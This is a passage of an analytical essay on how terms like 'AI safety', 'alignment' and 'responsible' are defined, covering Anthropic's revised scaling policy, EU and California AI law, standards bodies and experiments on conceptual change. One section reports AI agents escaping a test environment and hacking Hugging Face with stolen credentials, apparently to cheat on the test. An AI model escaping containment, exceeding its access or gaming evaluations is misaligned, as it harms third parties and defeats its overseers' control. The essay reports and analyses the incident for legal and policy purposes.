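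In *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering* (2022), the philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler discuss who is responsible when an AI system causes harm that no person intended or could easily have prevented. They argue that the dispute is partly about what "responsible" means, and that people should choose between the possible concepts by asking why responsibility matters to us. Their approach makes it easier to see that a company can adopt Ng's slogan, "responsible AI", without accepting responsibility when something goes wrong.

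### "Responsible scaling" without the pause

The word "responsible" has also been applied to a policy whose contents changed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. "Scaling" is the industry's word for training larger and more capable models, and some critics objected at the time that the name assumed there was a responsible way to do this. Defenders could point out that the policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a certain threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind.

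Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It kept the name and dropped the commitment to pause.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards aren't ready** | Anthropic pauses | No general commitment to pause |
| **The strictest safeguards** | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| **Plans for reducing risk** | Conditions for going ahead | Public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |
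| **Reports on overall risk** | A trial version in 2025 | Every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic also says it will try to follow the industry recommendations if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't easily argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive. Second, it said that an "anti-regulatory political climate" made governments unlikely to act when a model crossed a threshold. Third, it said that the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company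 to achieve. A report by the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

The policy itself adds that if one company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that making promises alone didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

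Anthropic says it could have kept its old promises by defining the higher safety levels in a way that made them easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. In Stevenson's terms, this would have been a hidden persuasive definition, because the levels would have kept their reassuring names while requiring less. Anthropic instead announced the weaker commitment and gave its reasons, as Aberdein's test requires.

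The word "responsible" is harder to judge. The old policy required Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. The new one is about the total risk from everyone's models, including what might happen if Anthropic fell behind. Either could be a sincere view of what responsibility requires. But people had approved of the name partly because of the promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change, concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company this way. This is one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, employees were using the pledge to answer doubts about the company's conduct.

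The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 was still called a "Responsible Scaling Policy". Anthropic could drop the word "responsible", since OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted broadly similar policies without it in the title. People who know only the name have no reason to suspect that the policy changed, though they could find out what changed by reading the document.

### When "safety" became a reproach

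Stevenson also described the opposite move, in which the speaker keeps a word's descriptive meaning but changes the feelings attached to it. His reformer could have said that culture was only fool's gold and that the true precious metal was imaginative sensitivity. This would have had much the same effect as redefining "culture".

The US vice president, J. D. Vance, did something like this at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, when he said "I'm not here to talk about AI safety" and that his subject was AI opportunity. By contrasting the two, he made talk of safety sound like a refusal of AI's benefits, without saying anything new about what safety covered. Ng welcomed the emphasis on opportunity in his letter that week. Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name the same month.

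David Krueger complains that opponents have tied "AI safety" to "wokeness", a tactic that combines both moves by changing what people think the term covers and how they feel about it. "Woke" had already changed in the same way. LaCroix and colleagues recall that it described being alert to racial injustice before the political right made it a term of abuse for anything too liberal.

Stevenson saw that relying on a word's good reputation is risky, because the word can lose it. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates spends much of the first book defending justice against Thrasymachus, who is making it sound foolish, and only later defines it. Stevenson thought this was the right order, because if "justice" had become an insult, Socrates's definition would have disgraced the arrangement he wanted to honour. People who extended "AI safety" to biased hiring systems took a similar risk. They gained the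 approval the term had in 2023, but some of them later faced the hostility towards it.

The change in mood hasn't reached every audience. In February 2026 Anthropic complained that discussions of safety had yet to gain much traction in the federal government, but the same announcement introduced a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". The company evidently still expects customers, employees or lawmakers elsewhere to hear "safety" as praise. Chen, by contrast, objects from the left that the word is too comfortable. The evidence for all these reactions comes from speeches and from people with a stake in the argument, so it shows how politicians and campaigners use the word but not how most people hear it.

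### Can a definition be persuasive and right?

Someone who defends a new definition of "safety" can accept all of this and reply that persuasion is sometimes justified. Stevenson would have agreed. Some philosophers called metaphysics "meaningless" because nobody could test its claims by observation or establish them by logic. Stevenson thought they had noticed a real difference between metaphysics and science, and that it was useful to point it out. But the difference gave them only part of a case for rejecting metaphysics, and the insulting word made the case seem complete.

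Evidence also matters in arguments over definitions. Two people who mean different things by "just" may agree about every effect of a law that either has mentioned and still disagree about whether to praise it. Stevenson pointed out that one of them might then discover further effects of what he had been calling just, dislike them, and give up his definition. Similarly, someone who defines an aligned system as one that does what its operator wants might change her mind after seeing how readily such a system helps with telephone scams. Stevenson warned that this won't always happen, because people can know all the same facts and still want different things.

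Keeping the old definition isn't neutral either. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, from a French research laboratory that studies language, discusses another version of Stevenson's example. One man says a friend lacks culture because he is badly educated and has read little. The other answers that the friend is imaginative and original, and so has a deeper culture than many better-educated people. Stevenson treats only the second man as a persuader. ICAR objects that the first man is also using a definition, and its prestige, to exclude the friend. Engineers who say AI researchers have misused "safety" are in the first man's position. Their definition is older, and often more exact, but they too have an interest in which problems are called safety problems.

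So a charge of persuasion can't settle whether a definition is good, but it can help a listener find the missing argument. The simplest way to look for it is to restate the proposal without the approving word. Ng's proposal is then that people should worry about how others use AI and not about how companies build it, which the flight-booking model is enough to put in doubt. Ren and colleagues' is that making models more capable would not produce some research as a by-product, which is plausible and testable. Anthropic's is a promise to publish goals and risk reports and to keep training models when it judges the risks justified, without a general promise to pause. A reader could think this is the best one company can do under the circumstances and still not think it deserves the name.

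## The view that law and standards can fix meaning

If researchers can't agree on what "safety" and "alignment" mean, legislatures and standards bodies might be able to decide for them. A legislature can write a definition into a statute and fine companies that ignore it, without persuading anyone that the definition is a good one. Standards bodies have less power, but companies often have to follow their documents to satisfy a regulator or a customer.

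### Control over words as a political choice

Herman Cappelen and his critics argue about how much control people have over meaning. In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Matthieu Queloz and Friedemann Bieber answer that a society partly decides how much control it has by choosing which institutions to build.

They begin with the philosopher Mark Richard's comparison of a new concept to a new gene variant, which may or may not spread through a population. People influence which gene variants spread, even when they don't mean to, so the comparison need not mean that conceptual engineers are helpless. For example, when factory soot blackened the trees, birds could easily see pale peppered moths, and dark ones became more common.

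Institutions allow more direct control. The World Health Organization periodically revises its classification of diseases, which doctors, insurers, regulators and drug companies all use. Lawyers learn the concepts of their legal system in training, and central authorities can change those concepts for the whole profession. Cappelen could reply that such bodies control only how a profession talks, not what words mean in English. But that control is almost all a research community needs if it wants companies and officials to follow its definition.

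Queloz and Bieber don't conclude that societies should build more of these institutions. They borrow the political theorist Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which holds that people should give an institution only as much power as they would risk leaving in the wrong hands. Victor Klemperer, who recorded how the Nazis used language, met young people who sincerely wanted to make up for their poor education but fell back into Nazi ways of thinking as soon as anyone mentioned heroism. For twelve years, the regime had used the word more and more exclusively for military daring, without needing to announce a definition.

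Their other reason for caution is that democracy needs the consent of the people it governs. A government that controlled the concepts people use to judge its legitimacy could manufacture that consent. Queloz and Bieber imagine a country with free elections and a powerful Ministry of Conceptual Engineering. Even if voters chose which concepts the ministry should promote, the ministry would influence how they understood their own interests at the next election.

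Queloz and Bieber respond to the objection that many existing concepts are oppressive and that making concepts hard to change protects them. They answer that the people who benefit from such concepts tend to be powerful already, and would probably take over any new power to change them. This is a good argument against a general power over language but a weaker one against a narrow power, and they accept narrow powers. They think law and medicine need shared technical terms. The people who set those terms should keep to one domain, say openly that they are changing a concept, and answer to others who can remove them.

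By these tests, a parliament may define which AI accidents companies must report, but a government should not restrict companies to calling a model "aligned" only when its answers agree with official policy.

### Generic and specific concepts

In *The distinction between generic and specific concepts* (2025), Ibo van de Poel explains why some concepts are harder to change by authority than others. He treats the difference between generic and specific concepts as one of degree. People use generic concepts, such as "control", "freedom" and "responsibility", in many settings or for many purposes. Specific concepts have a limited function in a particular setting, and experts have often designed them for it.

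Engineers, voters and moral philosophers all talk about control, but they need the word for different purposes. In debates about self-driving cars, the concept is meant to reduce the risk to other people and help decide who is responsible for a crash. The dominant concept is "operational control", which a person has if she can causally influence what happens. This works badly when the car drives itself, so some philosophers have proposed "meaningful human control", which requires, roughly, that the car respond to a person's reasons and that people can trace its behaviour back to her. They can do this without changing what it means for a thermostat to control a heater or for voters to control a government.

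Van de Poel gives four reasons why generic concepts are hard to redesign. A generic concept has no single function, so there is no agreed test of whether a new version is better. It is so closely connected with other concepts that changing it would change them too. So many people use it, often without being able to say exactly what they mean, that no designer could get them all to change. Finally, nobody has clear authority to redesign it, and he adds, citing Queloz and Bieber, that a government that tried might become authoritarian.

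The point about jobs is true almost by definition, because he defines generic concepts partly by their lack of one clear job. The others are claims about language and politics, and the history of "AI safety" fits them fairly well. He thinks authorities do better when they introduce a specific concept and leave generic ones alone, as a Harvard committee did with "brain death".

"Safety" is a generic concept by this standard. "Critical safety incident", a term in California law, is specific because it defines when a company must send a report. "Alignment" became more generic as it spread from a few researchers to chat-model developers and critics of social media. Van de Poel notes that specific concepts can change in this way when people use them in new settings.

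If he is right, lawmakers should define narrow terms and leave the broad words alone. European lawmakers did this in the EU's AI Act, which defined 68 terms when it became law, including "safety component" but not "safety" or "alignment".

### How a statutory definition binds

Lawmakers usually say at the start of a list of definitions where those definitions apply. The list in the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, begins "For the purposes of this Regulation". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows that the list in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, begins "For purposes of this chapter". These phrases let lawmakers give a word whatever meaning the law needs without claiming that anyone else uses it that way. A company can't escape a duty under the law by pointing out that most people mean something else by the word,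 but the law doesn't require anyone to change how they use the word elsewhere.

A statutory definition is a stipulation that the state can enforce. Readers who disliked Paul Christiano's definition of "aligned" could ignore it, but a company that dislikes a legal definition has to comply with it until lawmakers amend the text or a court interprets it differently.

"Systemic risk" is an example of how definitions, thresholds and penalties work together. The AI Act defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which are models that can do many kinds of task. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products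 that other companies build on the model.

The EU AI Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" would be hard to apply by itself, because it covers capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the most advanced models keep changing. Lawmakers therefore added a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations during training, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 3 Key Definitions* explains. The full text, available in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), connects the threshold to duties and penalties. A company whose model crosses it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks. If that fails, the company must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

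California's threshold is ten times higher. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and some duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows the state's attorney general to seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

Lawmakers can also change a definition on a fixed date. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amendment to the AI Act that revised "safety component", a term that helps determine which AI systems face the strictest rules. Under the old wording, a component counted if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The amendment specifies that a component has a safety function when it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to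 health and safety. It also excludes AI that companies use only for purposes such as convenience or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The new meaning took effect on 27 July 2026 for everyone the Act covers.

Legal definitions can be vague, and someone still has to decide when an impact is "significant" or harm is "foreseeable". But a regulator or judge has the authority to settle such questions, which nobody on the AI Alignment Forum had.

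### Two laws, two ideas of danger

The EU and California have defined the dangers of advanced AI quite differently. The EU's definition is broad. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, counts major accidents and disruption of critical sectors as systemic risks, but also harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

California's definition of "catastrophic risk" is much narrower. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to a disaster. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and it must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crime that the model commits autonomously, or loss of control. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly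 lists several exclusions. For example, information doesn't count if people can already get it elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as lost property.

Suppose a widely used model floods an election with false stories. This could be a systemic risk in the EU, but it is a catastrophic risk in California only if it leads to deaths or damage on the scale, and in one of the ways, that the state's law specifies. The two definitions resemble the broad and catastrophic conceptions of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. Lawmakers have fixed a meaning in each jurisdiction, but researchers' disagreement about which dangers matter most persists in the difference between the laws.

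Legal definitions can influence how people use a term outside the law. Large developers in California must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. They must also publish reports on new models, and the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that they can include these in the documents they already release with each model. The employees who write these documents and the people who read them will probably get used to the legal sense of "catastrophic risk".

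The same definition limits what the law can do about misleading language. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, developers may not lie about catastrophic risks, how they manage them, or whether they follow their own frameworks. SB 53 does not stop a company from exaggerating how "aligned" its chatbot is in other respects.

New York passed a law of this kind in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the act's author built on SB 53. Lawmakers can use words like "responsible" and "safety" in a title to win approval for a bill, whatever its definitions cover.

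### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find material that would help them cheat on the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests, and that it had found no effect on its other public models and datasets.

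The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four kinds of harm. SB 53 lists the kinds of critical safety incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes three, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* adds a fourth, deliberate evasion of safeguards. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger. The table applies both definitions to the published facts.

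| Law | Kind of incident | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act** | Death or serious harm to someone's health | No reports of any |
| **AI Act** | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not, since Hugging Face reported limited effects |
| **AI Act** | Violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Possibly, if the agents accessed personal data |
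| **AI Act** | Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable for property, depending on the cost and on what counts as serious |
| **SB 53** | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), causing death or injury | No |
| **SB 53** | Harm from a catastrophic risk that came about | No, since the reported damage was far below the threshold |
| **SB 53** | Loss of control that causes death or injury | No, because there was loss of control but no reported injury |
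| **SB 53** | Deceiving the developer to get around its controls | Arguable |

In Europe, the first question is whether the Act applies at all. The version in force from 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, has the same definition of a serious incident and excludes research and testing that a company does before putting a model on the market. This exclusion seems to cover the unreleased research model that was mainly responsible for the breach. It doesn't apply to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as planned testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside one. The exclusion helps OpenAI less if one of the models was already on sale, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says that only one of the two models in the test was unreleased.

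In California, the best argument for reporting the breach rests on the deception clause, which is narrower than Wharton's summary suggests. The model must deceive its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. The state could also argue that a model that attacks another company without instructions is more likely to cause a catastrophe. But escaping from a test environment isn't the same as deceiving the people who run it, and the agents used stolen credentials to deceive Hugging Face's servers, not OpenAI.

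New York's law was irrelevant to the breach, since WXXI News reported in October 2026 that it would take effect on 1 January 2027.

On the published facts, neither law clearly required a report, though a judge with access to more evidence might disagree. A definition that requires death or injury is easy to apply, but it leaves out cases in which a system escapes control without hurting anyone. Lawmakers could include such near misses, but they would then have to say which of the many small failures that occur during testing a company should report.

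On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The allegations remain unproven. Neither CBS News nor IBTimes UK mentions SB 53 in its account of the lawsuit. This may be because the breach fits SB 53's definitions poorly, but lawyers choose claims for many reasons.

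### What standards define

Technical standards can become nearly as binding as laws. In the EU, a company that follows certain official standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it has met the corresponding legal requirements. The 2026 amendment (EUR-Lex) requires the Commission to ask European standards bodies for documents that make it easier to comply with both the AI Act and older product laws at once. Engineers on a standards committee can therefore influence what the law requires in practice.

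The main standards bodies use "safety" in a fairly traditional way. The international bodies ISO and IEC, in their general guide to writing safety standards, define it much as safety science usually does, as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The US standards agency NIST says in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework that a safe AI system should not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The ISO and IEC definition leaves room for judgement about which risks are tolerable, while NIST's leaves room for judgement about the conditions.

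NIST lists safety, fairness and privacy as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. Biased hiring software can therefore fail NIST's test of fairness without anyone having to call it unsafe, which avoids much of the argument about whether such bias is a safety problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would presumably object that this separation makes it easier to assign safety and fairness harms to different teams.

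Neither document defines "alignment" as a property of AI systems, and there seems to be no widely accepted definition. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists "alignment" among several widely used terms that often lack precise, consistent definitions, and notes that it can mean alignment with a particular user or with the values of society.

Their report sets out an agenda for protecting AI systems and dealing with AI-enabled attacks. They consulted more than 20 experts, 14 of whom attended a workshop to refine and score the proposals. "Clarify language through a standard taxonomy" ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but didn't make the top ten for importance. The cost-effectiveness ranking accounts for how hard a task is and how much people are already doing about it. So the experts seem to have thought that shared terms would be worth the effort, but that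 other things mattered more.

Gekker and colleagues suggest a glossary that editors keep up to date, workshops for researchers from different communities, and surveys of how people use the main terms. They also suggest testing whether new definitions help people understand, which proposals of this kind rarely include. They warn against standardising too early, because some disagreements over terms reflect real differences in assumptions or goals. In those cases, they think a glossary should include all the competing definitions rather than just one.

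Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclose that several of their recommendations, including more security standards and audits, could bring those companies business. RAND, the research organisation where some of the other authors work, arranged an independent review for this reason. The proposed taxonomy is less likely to make anyone money. A small group's ranking still can't show how much the wider field wants a taxonomy.

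### Names that governments choose

Governments also influence language by naming things. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments removed "safety" from the name of a public body that other people have to mention, and neither had to define the word to do so.

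The British choice didn't remove the ambiguity. Gekker and colleagues point out that "AI security" can mean either protecting AI systems from cyberattacks or the implications of advanced AI for national security. The first meaning leaves out much of what the institute's old name suggested, while the second is vague enough to include much of it.

Rival governments can also choose different names for the same thing. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Express Tribune reported that the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name suggests talks about systems far more capable than people, while the Chinese name could cover any AI system. Neither government can impose its term on the other, but officials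 can still hold the talks if they agree on what to discuss.

Adopting a new official name gives governments much less control over language than defining a term in law, because no one is fined for continuing to say "AI safety". But the new name appears in job advertisements, research grants and news reports, so people see it far more often than the definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act.

### Ordinary usage after the breach

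People commented publicly on the Hugging Face breach without waiting to find out whether it was a "critical safety incident" under Californian law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, joined two lawmakers from other states in an open letter that called the agents' behaviour "alarming" and "a warning shot to us all", and urged AI companies to negotiate a safety pact. Wiener could consistently treat the breach as a serious safety failure even if it fell outside his own law's definition, because the definition governs which reports companies must send and he was free to use "safety" in its ordinary sense elsewhere.

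Even the number of incidents depends on what people count. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents involving loss of control but had told investigators about more than 80. The larger figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. If SB 53's requirement of death or injury applied, the number could be zero.

The legal definitions may reach few readers. Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but they must consider the risks to trade secrets and security when they do. Most people will therefore learn what counts as an AI safety incident from the news.

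Bonta blamed the breach on a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson spoke of "misaligned model activity" and said that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Bonta's focus on the company's decisions and OpenAI's focus on the models' behaviour can both be accurate, since a company can fail to contain a misaligned model. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 defines "misaligned", and a definition in either law would not oblige a spokesperson to use the word that way when talking to a reporter.

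## What deliberate changes of terms elsewhere show

The AI terms are too few and too recent to show whether deliberate changes of meaning usually work. Astronomers, doctors and language academies have been trying for longer, and psychologists, philosophers and economists have run experiments on parts of the process. Some deliberate changes succeeded, so Cappelen's pessimism looks too strong as a general rule, but the groups that succeeded had advantages that AI researchers mostly lack.

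### Reasoning with a new sense

A new meaning is useful only if the people who accept it can think with it. Fischer calls this "conceptual control", the ability to bring one's understanding and reasoning into line with an explanation of what a word is supposed to mean. He reviewed experiments, many of them his own, which suggest that people sometimes lack this ability.

Several of the experiments were about the verb "see". It usually refers to eyesight, and what people see is normally in front of them, but it can also mean "know about". Participants read sentences such as "Joe sees the problems that lie ahead" and "Jack sees the problems he left behind". If "sees" means "knows about", there is nothing odd about the second sentence. But readers' pupils widened and they read more slowly when they reached "he left behind", which suggests they had assumed that the problems were in front of Jack.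 They also rated sentences like the first as more plausible. Other participants rated paraphrases about knowing one's past or future problems, and they found the ones about the past more plausible, since the past is easier to know. In a preliminary study, people had said confidently that it was a mistake to infer a thing's position from this use of "see".

Fischer thinks this happens when one sense of the word is much more prominent than the others, people understand the rarer sense by taking the common one and ignoring parts of it, and some central parts of the common sense still apply while others don't. Announcing a special sense of the word doesn't prevent the mistake. Fischer thinks the philosopher A. J. Ayer made it. Ayer explained a sense of "see" in which Macbeth could see a dagger that wasn't there, and then argued as if Macbeth must have been seeing something, though not a physical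 object.

The "see" experiments tested a familiar secondary sense, not one that participants had just learned. A study of the philosophers' technical use of "zombie" came closer to testing a new sense and found similar mistakes, but it was unpublished when Fischer cited it. His conclusion about new definitions is therefore partly an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, since a newly invented sense will be rarer than any established one.

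Fischer advises choosing a word whose usual sense says too little, so that the new definition only has to add to it. Christiano's narrow definition of "aligned" instead takes something away for readers who expect an aligned system both to try to help and to do no harm. They have to keep the first expectation and drop the second, although the two normally go together. They might accept the definition, agree that the telephone-scam model is aligned, and still relax a little when they hear the word. Whether this happens depends partly on how dominant the ordinary sense is. Fischer says that researchers had found the effect only for words whose main sense made up at least two-thirds of uses, and nobody seems to have counted the uses of "aligned" in this way.

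Frequent use can weaken the effect. People now use the ending "-phobic" more often for hostile attitudes than for medical conditions. In one experiment, "homophobic" still made readers think of a mental health condition, but the association no longer influenced their later judgements.

### Pluto, seagulls and a disguised survey

Philosophers have proposed many new meanings but made little effort to spread them. In *Conceptual Revision in Action*, Landes and Reuter (2025) point out that the best-known successes, such as the distinction between sex and gender and the renaming of "gross stress reaction" as post-traumatic stress disorder, came from outside conceptual engineering. Landes and Reuter themselves tried to change two concepts.

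Landes and Reuter recruited 1,091 people online and gave 730 of them an explanation either of why astronomers don't count Pluto as a planet or of why palaeontologists count birds as dinosaurs. Some read about 200 words, and others read a longer version with pictures. Between an hour and a half and three days later, the same people received a survey that seemed unrelated. It came from a different account, looked different, and hid the important question among others about things like chairs or Taylor Swift. The disguise mattered because people who know what a survey is for often give the answers they think the researchers want. Landes and Reuter then compared 548 of the people who had read an explanation with 361 who had not.

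| Task | "Planet" | "Dinosaur" |
|---|---|---|
| **Pick the planets or dinosaurs from a list** | Changed | Changed |
| **Finish "Pluto is ..." or "Dinosaurs are ..."** | Changed | No clear change |
| **List three features that come to mind** | Changed | No clear change |

In the two open-ended tasks, the share of people who called Pluto a planet was about 20 percentage points lower among those who had read an explanation, but the share who called dinosaurs extinct did not differ significantly. People could therefore learn to classify a seagull as a dinosaur and still think of dinosaurs as extinct.

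A second study, with 180 people, suggested reasons for the difference. When asked directly, 49 per cent agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, but only 16 per cent agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. Participants also thought Pluto was much more like a typical planet than eagles were like a typical dinosaur. Landes and Reuter suspect that earlier publicity had prepared people for the change to "planet", so that one more explanation was enough. They accept that the list task might measure what people have learned about Pluto rather than a change in their concept of a planet, and that a change would have to survive for years, not days, to count as lasting.

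Nobody could run quite the same experiment on "aligned". Landes and Reuter chose cases in which most of the relevant experts agreed, partly because they thought it unethical to spread a concept that wasn't in participants' interests. They could quote NASA and *Scientific American* in their explanations. Researchers explaining "aligned" honestly would have to say that the experts disagree, which would give readers less reason to change their minds. But a disguised second survey would be a good way to test how well people remember and apply a particular company's definition.

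### How large a minority has to be

Changing one person's concept is not enough if everyone around her goes on as before. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied how a few people can change a group's habits. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

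Centola and colleagues then planted people in the groups who always used a different name. Where the planted people made up less than 25 per cent of a group, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. Where they made up 25 per cent or more, most people switched, and at 25 to 27 per cent the final share using the new name was between 72 and 100 per cent. In one pair of groups, a single extra planted person made the difference between failure and success.

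Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) shows what the figure can depend on. The experiment divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, usually of 20, whose members repeatedly chose between blue and green. At first, everybody earned more by choosing blue. Over time, green became the more profitable choice for a growing number of people, until everyone would have been better off if the group had switched. But anyone who chose a different colour from their partner paid a penalty, which was larger when fewer people in the group had chosen the same colour as them.

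The model predicts that a group will tip once the share of people who have switched reaches

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (b / p),

where b is what a person gains from choosing the colour she now prefers and p is the largest possible penalty for failing to match. If she gains nothing, she should follow the majority, so the threshold is a half. If the gain is 40 per cent of the penalty, the threshold falls to 30 per cent.

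With a threshold of 43 per cent, none of six groups switched away from blue, even though everyone knew that preferences were changing. All six switched with a threshold of 30 per cent, and five of six switched with 23 per cent. When participants could choose the penalty themselves, they set it so high that five of six groups stayed with blue. Most of the people who tried to start a change would have earned more if everyone had stuck to blue.

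Andreoni and colleagues then kept the threshold at 43 per cent and tried other ways of helping groups to change. A poll in which people could say which colour they preferred worked best, and five of six groups switched after it. Showing people one another's choices immediately hardly helped, and only one of six groups switched. Andreoni and colleagues think this discouraged people who might have started a change, because they could see that most others were still choosing blue.

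The poll gives some support to Gekker and colleagues' recommendation to survey how AI security terms are used. But it worked in a game where nearly everybody had come to want the same change and only needed to learn that the others did too. A poll of AI researchers might instead show that they want "alignment" to mean different things.

### Two centuries of spelling

Written records cover much longer periods than experiments do. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) follows 2,541 changes in English and Spanish through about five million digitised texts from 1800 to 2008. It compares changes that an official body ordered, changes that an informal body recommended, and changes that nobody directed.

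Spelling reforms by the Royal Spanish Academy, an official body, affected 23 words in the sample of books, for example changing *quando* ("when") to *cuando*. Writers switched quickly after each reform, and the switch took about as long after the 1954 reform (2,774 books in the sample) as after the 1815 reform (59 books). American dictionaries, which are informal bodies, promoted spellings such as "center". Americans adopted these gradually and at different times for different words. "Behavior" overtook "behaviour" almost a century before "behaviors" overtook "behaviours". Other changes happened without direction from any body. For example, one of two equivalent endings for a Spanish verb form fell from about 80 per cent of uses to about 20 per cent over two centuries.

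Amato and colleagues explained all three patterns with one model. Each year, some writers follow the authority's advice, most of the others copy whichever form is already common, and a few always stick to one form. The model fits the data best if about 20 per cent of the persuadable writers follow the Spanish academy in a given year, about 2 per cent follow the American dictionaries, and almost none follow any authority in most of the undirected cases. With these values, an old Spanish spelling that made up 58 per cent of uses when a reform took effect would fall to about 9 per cent in ten years. A British spelling that made up half of American uses would fall only to about 42 per cent in that time.

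This is good evidence that a recognised authority can change how even a large population writes. It is weaker evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because Amato and colleagues included only changes that did happen. The changes they studied were also in spelling, grammar and word choice ("rubbish" or "garbage", for example), not in what a word means. A writer can switch from "centre" to "center" without giving up any opinion, but an engineer who accepts a broad definition of "safety" may have to accept that her field includes work she thinks doesn't belong there.

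### Pluto after the vote

The 2006 definition of "planet" changed what the word means, and the assembly of astronomers that adopted it had the standing to do so. Most astronomers now use the definition, though Landes and Reuter mention a few prominent opponents.

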